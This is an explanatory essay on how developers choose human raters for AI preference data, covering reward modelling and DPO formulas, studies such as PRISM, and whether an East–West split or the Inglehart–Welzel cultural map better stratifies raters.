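# Sampling human preference data for AI alignment: an East–West split or a continuous map of cultural values

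## What are preference data, and whose preferences do they hold?

Preference data are records of which of several AI responses a person preferred, or how a person rated one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records late in training, once a model can write fluent text. They rely on raters, the people who make these judgements, because much of what makes one answer better than another (how blunt to be, when to refuse, whether to bring faith into a conversation about grief) is easier to recognise than to write down. But people with different values can disagree about which answer is better, so researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to design AI systems for people whose values differ, have started to ask how developers should pick their raters.

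### From a choice to a training signal

An item of preference data has a prompt, some candidate responses and a choice. Suppose a user writes that her mother is growing frail, and asks whether to take her in or look for a care home. Response A starts from what a child owes a parent, and Response B from what the user can manage without giving up her job. A rater reads both and picks one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such choices. Raters chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose between two responses at each turn, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

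The usual next step is to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Nobody tells it what the scores should be. It infers them from the choices, with the help of an assumption about how scores and choices relate. That assumption is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. In words: the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the scores:

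P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well.

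Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The language model supplies the score itself, through the change in its own habits. Write π(A) for the probability that it now produces response A, and π₀(A) for the probability that a frozen copy from before this training produces it. The score is then

s(A) = β · log(π(A) / π₀(A))

where β is a constant that sets how tightly training holds the model to the frozen copy. Put s in place of r in the Bradley–Terry formula, train on the same choices, and the model grows likelier to write the responses that raters picked relative to the ones they passed over. In their plain form, neither method has a term for who the rater was.

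Bai and colleagues tested whether the scores can be read as probabilities. For the reward model they trained on helpfulness data alone, predicted and actual choices matched closely. They concluded that users would prefer the trained model at a predictable rate "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

### Why the mix of raters matters

In survey statistics, the population is everyone whose preferences the data should reflect, and the sample is the people who give judgements. In stratified sampling, the researcher divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of people from each. The allocation is the rule that determines those numbers.

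Suppose the chatbot in the example of the frail mother has 1,000 users, 800 in the north of a country and 200 in the south. In the north, 30% of people prefer response A, the one about duty. In the south, 80% do. The developer can afford 100 raters. A proportionate allocation takes 80 northerners and 20 southerners, of whom 24 and 16 choose A. That makes 40 votes out of 100, so B gets the higher score. An equal allocation takes 50 people from each region, of whom 15 northerners and 40 southerners choose A. That makes 55 votes, so A gets the higher score. The chatbot will now lean towards A in both regions, although nobody's preferences have changed.

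Neither allocation is a mistake. The proportionate one tracks what the average user wants, and the equal one gives each region the same weight. Choosing between them means judging how much different people's values should count, whether or not the developer has thought about it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) state the general formula in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*: when the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone, the share of a population that favours an answer is the sum of each group's weight times the share within that group. They also point out that a model can match the total and still get every group wrong. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an answer, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the correct average of 50%.

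A researcher can also correct the proportions afterwards by counting some raters' choices more heavily than others'. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They had 23,404 participants in the US and UK compare 28 models. They drew roughly equal numbers of comparisons from 22 strata of age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match census shares. Because one person could belong to several strata, they used a statistical model to separate the effect of being young, for example, from that of being a Democrat. Age mattered most, with a model's rank changing by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and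 tenth among those over 55. This is a problem for studies that stratify by culture alone, because they leave the age mix to chance. Weighting can increase the influence of a small stratum, but it can't make up for one that nobody sampled.

Who gives the ratings probably matters little for questions with a plain factual answer, but there is better than anecdotal evidence that it matters for contested ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation that used ratings of 21 language models. The researchers drew a small group of people, chose one model by the group's average rating, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. When the group was all men, the US sample as a whole tended to end up with a model it liked less. When the group was all white, average satisfaction across the sample appeared if anything slightly higher than with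 a representative panel of the same size, but non-white participants fared worse, a loss that the average hides. No model was the first choice of a majority. The simulation covers the choice among finished models, so it is indirect evidence about training, but it shows that the composition of a panel can change whom the outcome suits.

Instructions to raters do not remove the problem, and early projects hardly tried to solve it that way. Anthropic's team mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later labelled some of the same comparisons, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

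### Who the raters have been

For that early Anthropic dataset, the raters were US-based workers from two online job platforms, Mechanical Turk and Upwork. At first, roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data. The team picked regular "select" workers from among them, based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The select group grew to around 30, roughly half of them hired through Upwork. The team also tried an international pool but dropped it because spot checks suggested lower quality, though it made no systematic comparison. A demographic survey drew answers from 28 select workers and 115 others. Each rater's share of the data depended on how many tasks they took on, so the 115, who were less active, are a poor guide to whose judgements fill the dataset. Of the 28 select workers, about two-thirds were white and seven in ten had a degree.

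*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pool of workers in a companion project. These 324 US workers tried to provoke Anthropic's models into bad behaviour, and about 50 of them made some 80% of the attempts. Not every early pool was American, or even Western. According to a comparison by Kirk and colleagues, raters for a DeepMind project all lived in the UK, while more than half of the 19 raters who answered a survey for OpenAI's InstructGPT described themselves as Asian, with the Philippines and Bangladesh the most common countries of residence. The early raters are better described as few in number and not chosen to represent any population than as all Westerners.

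PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues built in late 2023, was an attempt to do better. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to the 21 models, often about values or controversies, and scored each response on a sliding scale. The team recruited through Prolific, with census-matched samples for the US and UK and separate smaller studies in 33 other countries. As a result, 42% of participants were born in the US or UK, and 48% lived there. More than twenty of the 75 countries contributed a single person. Sixty participants, or 4%, were born in Asia outside the Middle East, including nine each in India, Japan and South Korea and four in mainland China. Eleven participants lived in Japan, seven in South Korea and none in India, China or Indonesia. Everyone had to be fluent in English. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that even samples of 100 people give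 noisy rankings of models.

That history still matters because much later work has reused the same raters. *MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents 24,020 test items from 1,500 users in 75 countries, who are PRISM's participants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used each person's stated preferences (for creativity, factuality, safety and so on) to write new questions, each with one answer that fits those preferences and one that goes against them. *MVPBench* then compares models country by country, and reports that GPT-4o's own answers fitted users' preferences 5.6% of the time in Brazil and never in Honduras. But PRISM has only one participant born in Brazil and one born in Honduras, so those scores describe two individuals, based on questions a model wrote for them, and are almost no evidence about either country.

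Papers from 2026 still use the same pool. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it for experiments on personalised training. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses it to train reward models for particular countries, and found plentiful comparisons for seven: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. None of these is in East, South or Southeast Asia. There are also newer collections. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gathered a much larger set from five countries, including India and Brazil. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic preferences from the answers to a values survey instead of hiring raters.

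These are all research datasets, and companies disclose less about the raters behind their products. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a special consultation with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the US, and all could read English. They ranked four responses to each of a series of contentious prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which is roughly where one would expect the choice of participants to affect the results. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, later released criteria that the same participants had written and rated for those prompts. The researchers caution that the condensed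 version of these criteria often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. OpenAI did not say in either publication who rates the responses used in its routine training.

The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many preference judgements still come from a very small pool of people, sometimes the developer's own staff. It adds that some developers now have an AI model do the judging, which moves the decision to that model and to whoever writes its instructions. A better sample of human raters would not directly change the model's judgements, but it could help in checking them.

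When humans do supply the choices, there are two proposals for recruiting raters more deliberately. The first is an East–West split, which sorts countries or people into Eastern and Western, often on the theory that the East is collectivist and the West individualist, and recruits a set number from each side. The second is to stratify by position on a value map, which plots countries by their average survey answers on a few continuous dimensions. The best-known example is the Inglehart–Welzel map, with one axis running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. A developer would recruit raters so that they cover the map. Either scheme only defines the strata, so the developer would still have to decide how many raters to recruit from each.

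## What does an East–West split capture, and what does it miss?

The East–West split comes from cross-cultural psychology, the field that compares how people in different societies think, feel and behave. In the 1990s, psychologists published two influential accounts of how East Asians and Americans differ, one about the self and the other about contradiction. Both differences might affect what a rater wants from a chatbot. But most of the evidence came from a few countries, and later, wider studies found that the rest of the world doesn't fall neatly into these two groups.

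### Two selves and two ways to settle an argument

*Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) proposes that cultures promote one of two broad views of the self. A person with an independent self sees herself as separate from others, and tries to be unique, pursue her own goals and say what she thinks. A person with an interdependent self sees herself through her relationships, and tries to fit in, further other people's goals and work out what they want without being told. In the article's example, an American host asks a friend what he would like in his sandwich, and the friend says turkey. A Japanese visitor might not know how to answer, because he expects a good host to remember what he likes and make it. Similarly, a chatbot that asks about a user's preferences before helping might seem respectful to one person and inattentive to another.

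Markus and Kitayama's paper presented a theory and reviewed earlier research rather than reporting a new survey, and its main examples were the United States and Japan. They located the independent self in American and many Western European cultures, and the interdependent self in Asia, Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe, so their division was not between East and West. They also warned that their account of the American self might fit white middle-class men best, and that a culture's prevailing view of the self does not determine how any one member sees herself.

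Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning about Contradiction*, ran experiments to test their expectation that Americans who met two conflicting claims would decide which was right, while Chinese people would look for some truth in both, a habit they called dialectical thinking. In the study closest to what raters do, 34 American and 32 Chinese graduate students at the University of Michigan read about a clash of values between mothers and daughters, then explained in writing what had caused it and how to resolve it. Coders classed 72% of the Chinese answers as compromises that addressed both sides, compared with 26% of the American ones. On a second dilemma, between studying and having fun, about half the Chinese students and 12% of the Americans compromised.

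Another of their studies compared 102 undergraduates at Michigan with 136 at Beijing University. Some students read one research finding on each of five topics, such as whether smokers tend to be thin. Others read that finding together with one that seemed to contradict it. Reading both findings made the Americans believe the more plausible one more strongly. It made the Chinese students believe the more plausible one less and the less plausible one more. Both groups made a mistake, since each came to believe a claim more strongly after reading evidence against it.

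The other studies, on preferences for proverbs and styles of argument, gave similar results. But all the participants were students, and all the Westerners attended the same American university. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) later widened the contrast to one between holistic East Asians, who attend to the whole situation, and analytic Westerners, who attend to the main object and its category.

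Part of the East–West split has held up well. *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), a meta-analysis led by Julie Spencer-Rodgers, combines 139 studies of 23,629 people in 28 countries, all using a questionnaire about how far people see themselves as contradictory and changeable. According to a summary by Setionago (2026), *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong scored highest, and several European and Latin American countries scored much lower. Most participants were urban university students, and there was little data from Africa or South Asia, so this is a finding about East Asia more than about "the East". The scores were also unrelated to collectivism. A developer who splits raters into East and West because the East is supposedly collectivist might well find a difference in how they handle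 contradiction, but would be wrong to attribute it to collectivism.

### Seven dimensions instead of one

*Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy* (Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, 2016) is the main test of whether the two selves describe the wider world. The team gave 62 statements about being independent or interdependent to 2,924 students in 16 countries, and found that the statements people tended to answer alike formed seven clusters. They then wrote a new questionnaire to measure these seven dimensions and gave it to 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They corrected for people's tendency to agree with any statement they are given, which varies between countries and can distort comparisons.

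Each dimension has an independent end and an interdependent end. On self-expression versus harmony, for instance, one statement is about saying what you think even when it doesn't suit the situation. The table shows averages for four of the six world regions the team compared, in standard deviations from the average across all six. Positive numbers indicate greater independence.

| Dimension (independent end first) | Western | South and East Asian | Sub-Saharan African | Latin American |
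|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vs similarity | 0.85 | −0.64 | −1.21 | 1.04 |
| Self-containment vs connection to others | 0.53 | −0.19 | 1.22 | 0.60 |
| Self-direction vs receptiveness to influence | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| Self-reliance vs dependence on others | −0.32 | −0.66 | −1.43 | 0.45 |
| Consistency vs variability | −0.22 | −0.79 | −0.41 | 0.85 |
| Self-expression vs harmony | 0.82 | −0.82 | −0.45 | 1.07 |
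| Self-interest vs commitment to others | −1.01 | −0.42 | 1.64 | 0.62 |

The 21 correlations between dimensions ranged from −0.89 to 0.88, and nine were negative. If cultures lay on one line from interdependent to independent, all 21 would be positive, because a group that scored high on one dimension would tend to score high on the rest. The most negative correlation, −0.89, was between self-containment and self-reliance. Groups whose members feel that their happiness is separate from their family's also tend to be groups whose members turn to other people for help.

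In the last row, Western samples leaned furthest towards commitment to others and Sub-Saharan African samples furthest towards self-interest, contrary to the expectation that Westerners put themselves first. Vignoles and colleagues interpret the African result as an adaptation to hard living conditions. The statements behind this dimension concern how people weigh their own success against their relationships, which is similar to the choice between duty and job in the example of the frail mother. Knowing only that a rater was Western would be a poor guide to which response they picked.

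Western and Asian samples differed reliably on only two dimensions, difference and self-expression. The test compared only 14 Western groups with nine Asian ones, so it could have missed smaller gaps. Sub-Saharan African and Latin American samples differed from each other on five dimensions, yet a scheme that divides the world into the West and everyone else puts them in the same stratum.

The regions were not uniform either. Both Japanese samples scored among the highest of all 55 on self-direction and self-containment, while the other Asian samples scored low. This is a problem because researchers have often used Japan to represent the East. The British samples did not share the Western emphasis on self-expression. Vignoles and colleagues warn against treating their six regions as a new set of rigid categories.

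The study has weaknesses. Most groups had between 70 and 200 people, recruited through students' families, workplaces or public squares. None of the groups came from India, and the team discarded nine others because of duplicated records. A more basic objection, from Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues, is that questionnaires may be unable to detect this kind of cultural difference. In 2009 they gave students from four countries five tasks instead. The Americans behaved most independently, the Japanese most interdependently, and two European groups fell in between. This is some evidence for a single line, but four countries are too few to show where the rest of the world would fall on it. A student's result on one task also didn't predict their result on another, so the line, if it exists, describes societies better than it describes individual raters.

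### Collectivist countries with independent selves

Latin America fits the East–West split worst. In *Outside the “Cultural Binary”*, Krys, Vignoles and colleagues (2022) combined the four international projects they could find that had measured how independent and interdependent people consider themselves in at least eight countries. Three of these used an older questionnaire that scores independence and interdependence separately. On independence, Latin American samples scored more than 2.2 standard deviations above samples from Confucian East Asia (China, Japan, South Korea and their neighbours) and more than 1.4 above samples from countries of Northwestern European heritage, which include the US. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. The Latin American and East Asian samples did not differ significantly on interdependence, so the Latin Americans weren't simply choosing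 higher numbers throughout.

The fourth project was the seven-dimension study, in which Latin American samples were more independent than East Asian ones on five dimensions. Vignoles worked on both papers, but other teams had collected some of the older data, so the finding does not depend on one group's methods. Yet the best-known index of national values, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, ranks both Latin American and East Asian countries as collectivist.

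Krys and colleagues suggest several explanations, including more mixed populations in Latin America and a history of herding and frontier settlement there, as opposed to rice farming in East Asia. These explanations are plausible but came after the fact, and the practical problem exists whether or not they are right. Suppose a developer has to place Brazilian raters in one of two groups. Geography would put them with the West, while Hofstede's index would put them with East Asia. Latin Americans' self-descriptions on the older questionnaire are further from East Asians' than North Americans' are. The labels "Eastern", "collectivist" and "interdependent" describe different sets of people, so the developer would have to choose one before recruiting anybody.

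Psychologists overlooked this for so long partly because of where they worked. Krys and colleagues counted the countries in published research on these two kinds of self and found that 42% of the locations were countries of Northwestern European heritage, 39% were in Confucian Asia, 3% were in Latin America and 1% were in Sub-Saharan Africa. Latin American colleagues also told them that journals often reject studies with the "wrong" result. If this anecdotal report is true, the published record makes the split look tidier than it is.

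### The split in AI research

Research on AI and culture often uses a related label, WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). The term began as a criticism of psychology for relying on people from such societies. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often treat WEIRD as another word for Western and use East Asians, who are easy to recruit, as the comparison group.

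An audit that compares a Chinese model such as DeepSeek with an American one has the same limitation. It can show that the two models differ, but not whether either suits a user in Lagos or Lima. An audit that scores models on a single scale from individualist to collectivist has the Latin American problem instead, because the auditor could not tell from a collectivist score whether the model's answers fit people who see themselves as independent.

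Qi and colleagues examined the five components of the WEIRD label separately to find out which ones matter. Joseph Henrich, who coined the term, has advised against this, saying it was meant to raise awareness and was not a theory. The researchers used answers from 64 countries and territories to 47 questions on social values, attitudes and stereotypes from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of people in many countries. They asked GPT-3.5 Instruct, an OpenAI model, to answer the same questions as an average person would, and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

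The researchers compared the model with a country using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution into the country's. Suppose a question has four options, and a country's people split evenly between the first two while the model puts all its probability on the first. Half the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. Dividing this by the largest possible distance, 3, gives a score of about 0.17. Lower scores mean a better fit.

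Each of the five components was associated with a better fit on its own. But rich countries also tend to be educated and industrialised, so the researchers used a single regression to estimate the effect of each component while holding the others constant. National income per head was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of −0.47 (negative because a better fit means a smaller distance). The Western label also predicted a better fit, at −0.32, though this result was barely statistically significant. Education, industry and democracy had no detectable effect of their own.

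The ranking of the top two deserves some caution because one is a continuous measure and the other a yes-or-no label. The label is also debatable. Qi and colleagues follow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations and so count the Philippines as Western, whereas Vignoles and colleagues put their Filipino samples in Asia.

The researchers told the model which country to imagine, then grouped countries by how closely its answers matched those of people there. Naming the country improved the fit slightly, but large gaps remained. The model fitted two groups of countries best. One contained the US and other English-speaking countries, along with parts of Western Europe and Latin America. The other contained the main East Asian countries and Russia. The countries it fitted worst were poorer and had less schooling. So a panel of raters from the US and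 East Asia would have drawn on two populations the model already matched fairly well, and left out those it matched worst.

GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models people use now. Qi and colleagues chose it because newer models such as GPT-4 tended to put nearly all their probability on one option and refused more questions, which made their answers hard to compare with people's. Current models may well show a different pattern. The study also measured a model's survey answers, not raters' choices between responses. The researchers suspect that human raters contributed to the bias, but they couldn't check because developers disclose so little about their raters.

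### When two groups are enough

An East–West split is cheap because a developer can recruit in two countries and work in two languages. It also gives large groups. With 500 raters in each of two groups, a developer can estimate the gap between their preferences to within about 6 percentage points. If the same 1,000 raters come from 20 countries, 50 from each, the margin for any pair of countries grows to about 20 points, which would hide all but the biggest disagreements. But the precision of the two-group estimate is less useful if the "Eastern" group mixes Japanese, Chinese and Filipino raters, because its average then depends on how many of each the developer happened to recruit.

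Some of the differences are also real and concern things developers ask raters about. East Asians seem more at ease with contradiction, which might affect whether a rater wants advice on a family quarrel to take a side. The Western and Asian samples in Vignoles and colleagues' study differed by more than one and a half standard deviations on self-expression versus harmony, which might affect how blunt a rater wants a chatbot to be. Both effects are guesses, since nobody in these studies was judging AI responses, but they are reasonable to test.

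An American panel and a Chinese panel would be a sensible design for a question like that, or for a product whose users live mostly in the US and China. But the developer should label them "American" and "Chinese", because other people will apply results labeled "West" and "East" to Brazil, where the contrast doesn't hold, and to Nigeria, which neither panel represents.

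## How is the Inglehart–Welzel map made, and what does a position on it mean?

The Inglehart–Welzel map is the main alternative to an East–West split. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel made it by placing countries according to how their people answered ten survey questions. Values run from traditional at the bottom to secular at the top, and from survival on the left to self-expression on the right. Sweden sits near the top right corner and Pakistan towards the bottom left.

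### From survey answers to coordinates

The answers come from the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which combine the World Values Survey with the European Values Study, a related survey that asks many of the same questions. Each round of interviews, or wave, usually has a representative sample of at least 1,000 people per country, according to *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health that uses the data. Each person takes part in only one wave, so researchers can use the surveys to track changes in a country but not in an individual.

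The World Values Survey contains several hundred variables, but five are enough to reproduce each axis, according to the guide *World Value Survey Data*. The table lists all ten, grouped as in *Inglehart's values*, a list of the questions. The last column shows how strongly each item correlates with its axis, using national averages from 65 societies in the 1990s. A correlation of 1 would mean that the item and the axis put countries in the same order with the same relative spacing.

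| Axis | Item | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation with axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional–secular | Importance of God, from 1 to 10 | Very important | 0.91 |
| Traditional–secular | Qualities that children should learn (autonomy index) | Obedience and religious faith, not independence and determination | 0.88 |
| Traditional–secular | Whether abortion is justifiable, from 1 to 10 | Never | 0.78 |
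| Traditional–secular | National pride | Very proud | 0.78 |
| Traditional–secular | Greater respect for authority in future | A good thing | 0.72 |
| Survival–self-expression | The two most important of four national goals (postmaterialist index) | Order and stable prices, not free speech and more say in government | 0.86 |
| Survival–self-expression | Happiness | Not very happy | 0.81 |
| Survival–self-expression | Whether homosexuality is justifiable, from 1 to 10 | Never | 0.78 |
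| Survival–self-expression | Signing a petition | Has not and would not | 0.77 |
| Survival–self-expression | Trust in other people | You have to be very careful | 0.56 |

Two of the items are indices. The autonomy index codes each quality as 1 if the respondent mentions it and 2 if not, then adds the codes for religious faith and obedience and subtracts those for independence and determination. Someone who mentions only faith and obedience scores (1 + 1) − (2 + 2) = −2, and someone who mentions only independence and determination scores +2. The postmaterialist index is 1 for someone who picks order and stable prices, 3 for someone who picks free speech and more say in government, and 2 for someone who picks one from each pair.

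Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map in order to place AI models on it, and describe each step. They began with 393,536 responses from 112 countries, collected between 2005 and 2022. Because a scale from 1 to 10 would otherwise outweigh a scale from 1 to 3, they first standardised the answers:

z = (answer − mean of all answers) / standard deviation of all answers

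An average answer becomes 0, and an answer one standard deviation above average becomes 1. They then applied principal component analysis, a method for summarising many correlated measurements in a few. It finds the weights w that make the following sum vary as much as possible from one respondent to the next:

PC1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

The second component, PC2, is the sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with PC1. The two components usually mix the items in a way that is hard to name, so a varimax rotation turns the axes, keeping them at right angles, until each item belongs mostly to one or the other. The rotation changes how much variation each axis explains but not the total. In Tao and colleagues' version, PC1 became the survival–self-expression axis and PC2 the traditional–secular one.

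The last step puts the scores on the scale of the published map, with formulas from the World Values Survey Association:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A respondent with a PC1 of 1 and a PC2 of −1 lands at x = 2.19 and y = −1.62. A respondent who is average on both lands at x = 0.38 and y = −0.01, slightly off the centre of the map. Tao and colleagues then averaged the positions of each country's respondents in each survey year, and averaged those yearly means to get one position per country. A country that changed between surveys therefore appears somewhere between its old and new positions.

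Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, averaged each country's answers to each item before running the analysis. They standardised these means, ran the analysis on 88 countries and applied the same two formulas. Their map probably has different units as a result. National averages vary much less than individuals do, so when the analysis starts from individuals, countries' scores are close together and the multipliers 1.81 and 1.61 widen the spread. When the analysis starts from national averages, the scores are already spread out, and the same multipliers stretch them further. It would be a mistake to measure the distance between one country's coordinates in one replication and another country's coordinates in the other.

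*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) gives every component of an axis equal weight, so it scores survey respondents and AI models by the same rule. This keeps the pattern of human answers from determining the weights, but it also makes a weak indicator such as trust count as much as a strong one.

Missing questions are a problem for every version of the map. Tao and colleagues had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each country had no valid answers to at least one of the ten items. All five have Muslim majorities, so a developer who recruited only from countries with complete scores would not be excluding countries at random.

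### What the two axes measure

The vertical axis, which is fairly easy to interpret, runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in traditional societies tend to say that God matters a great deal in their lives, want more respect for authority, take pride in their nation and reject abortion, while people in secular-rational societies tend to do the opposite. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and covers a more varied set of attitudes. At the survival end, people put economic and physical security first, are less happy, trust others less and are less tolerant of outsiders. At the self-expression end, they care more about having a say in decisions and are more accepting of homosexuality.

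The axis labels are interpretations, and they have shifted somewhat over time. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis as measuring how free people are from family obligations when they plan their lives. None of the five items on that axis is about family, but national averages on other questions give this description some support. In *World Value Survey Data*, the view that one must always love and respect one's parents, however they behave, correlates at 0.64 with survival values and 0.50 with traditional values. Having tried to make one's parents proud correlates at 0.83 with traditional values. If these attitudes carry over to how people judge chatbot responses, the response that starts from duty in the example of the frail mother should be most popular in countries towards the bottom left of the map.

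The map also captures some of the differences that the East–West split was meant to describe. In the same data, people in more traditional societies more often say that understanding other people's preferences matters more than expressing one's own, with a correlation of 0.62. This is close to the difference between the Japanese and American hosts in Markus and Kitayama's example. But Japan is one of the most secular countries on the map, so the traditional–secular axis would wrongly predict that Japanese people put expressing their own preferences first.

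*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) repeats a common claim that the two axes explain over 70% of the variation between countries in World Values Survey responses. Inglehart and Welzel originally claimed this only for the ten items used to make the map. Each standardised item has a variance of 1, so the ten items have a total variance of 10, and the two axes account for a little over 7 of it.

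That is a good summary of ten questions, but a much weaker guide to the hundreds of others. Inglehart also chose the ten because they represented the two dimensions well, which makes a high figure likely. Inglehart and Welzel recall in *Exploring the Unknown* (2005) that two dimensions explained over half of the variation between countries in an earlier analysis of more than twenty variables. The figure for the ten questions also applies to national averages, in which many differences between individuals cancel out. When Tao and colleagues analysed individual answers to the same questions, the first two components explained 39% of the variation. Researchers also dispute whether two is the right number of dimensions.

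### Wealth, work and religious heritage

The map is based on a revised version of modernisation theory, the idea that economic development changes what people believe. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) tested this idea against the view that cultures keep their values whatever happens to their economies. It used surveys of 65 societies with 75% of the world's population and found evidence for both. Richer societies were more rational, tolerant and trusting, but societies with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past remained distinctive. Members of different religions within a country differed much less from one another than countries did. Inglehart and Baker concluded that a religious tradition becomes part of a national culture, which schools and the media pass on even to people who never attend a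 service.

The revised theory has two stages, one for each axis. Industrialisation moves a society up the map, from religious to secular-rational authority. The growth of a service economy then moves it to the right, as people who can take survival for granted start to care more about autonomy and quality of life. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel argue that this second stage creates strong popular demand for democracy, whereas the first can lead to fascism or communism as easily as to democracy.

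In *Exploring the Unknown*, two economic measures (income per head and the share of workers in industry) explain 33% of the variation between countries on the vertical axis, cultural heritage explains 56%, and economics and heritage together explain 76%. On the horizontal axis, economics explains 76%, heritage 53%, and both together 79%. The separate figures overlap because Protestant countries, for instance, also tend to be rich, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes. But heritage adds 43 points to what economics explains on the vertical axis and only 3 on the horizontal one. The horizontal axis is therefore less distinctively cultural than its name suggests, and a developer who spreads raters along it will get something close to a spread from poor countries to rich ones. This may well be useful, since income was also the best predictor of how well GPT-3.5 matched a country's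 answers in Qi and colleagues' study.

Cultural heritage is most visible in societies whose positions differ from what their income, industry and years under communism would predict. Inglehart and Welzel found that Confucian societies were 1.25 units more secular than these factors predicted, and English-speaking societies were 0.72 units more traditional. This helps to explain why the United States is so much lower on the map than other rich countries.

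They also used economic measures and heritage to predict where 64 societies would fall in the surveys of 1999–2001. The average error was about 0.36 units on each axis, on a map roughly four units across. For the 12 societies that had no earlier survey, it was 0.34, compared with 0.99 for a guess that every society sits at the average. The weights in the formulas appear to come from the same 64 societies, so these low errors show that the model fits well, but not that it can forecast. Some individual errors were also large, such as Vietnam's, which was 1.15 units further towards self-expression than predicted.

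The map is useful for recruiting raters only if it stays fairly stable from one survey to the next. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, argue that, at the level of whole societies, the attitudes it uses are as stable as standard social indicators. Countries move mostly up and to the right as they become richer and better educated, but they tend to keep their relative positions. The World Values Survey calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression". A developer can use the map to find people who disagree without accepting that those at the top right are morally more advanced.

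### Scores, zones and quadrants

Researchers who say they sampled or tested raters "by the map" might mean that they used continuous scores, cultural zones or quadrants. A continuous score is a country's pair of coordinates. A cultural zone is one of the named groups that Inglehart and Welzel drew around countries, such as Confucian or Orthodox Europe. A quadrant is one of the four areas formed by dividing each axis at zero. Only the scores are continuous, so recruiting by zone or quadrant is as categorical as using an East–West split, though with more categories. Saakyan and colleagues avoid confusing the three by treating them as separate variables when they test what predicts raters' judgements.

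Zones reflect history and religion as well as survey answers. The Philippines, a Catholic country with a Spanish colonial past, belongs to the Latin American zone along with Guatemala. Countries in the same zone can also be far apart on the map. In the surveys of 1999–2001, Japan was 1.35 units from South Korea and 1.46 from China, which are also in the Confucian zone, but 0.81 from West Germany, which the survey still counted separately.

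The boundaries have also changed. *Association between culture and the preference for, and perceptions of, 11 routes of medicine administration* chose its countries using a map from the surveys of the early 2010s, which has nine zones, including one for the Baltic states. The 2023 map has eight, according to *Cultural values and digital gap*: African-Islamic, Catholic Europe, Confucian, English-speaking, Latin America, Orthodox Europe, Protestant Europe, and West and South Asia. In 2005, Inglehart and Welzel still treated Islamic societies and sub-Saharan Africa separately. They had so little data on the Islamic group that they counted the Muslims of India and Nigeria as two extra countries. If a developer gives each zone the same number of raters, these decisions determine how much influence Nigerians have.

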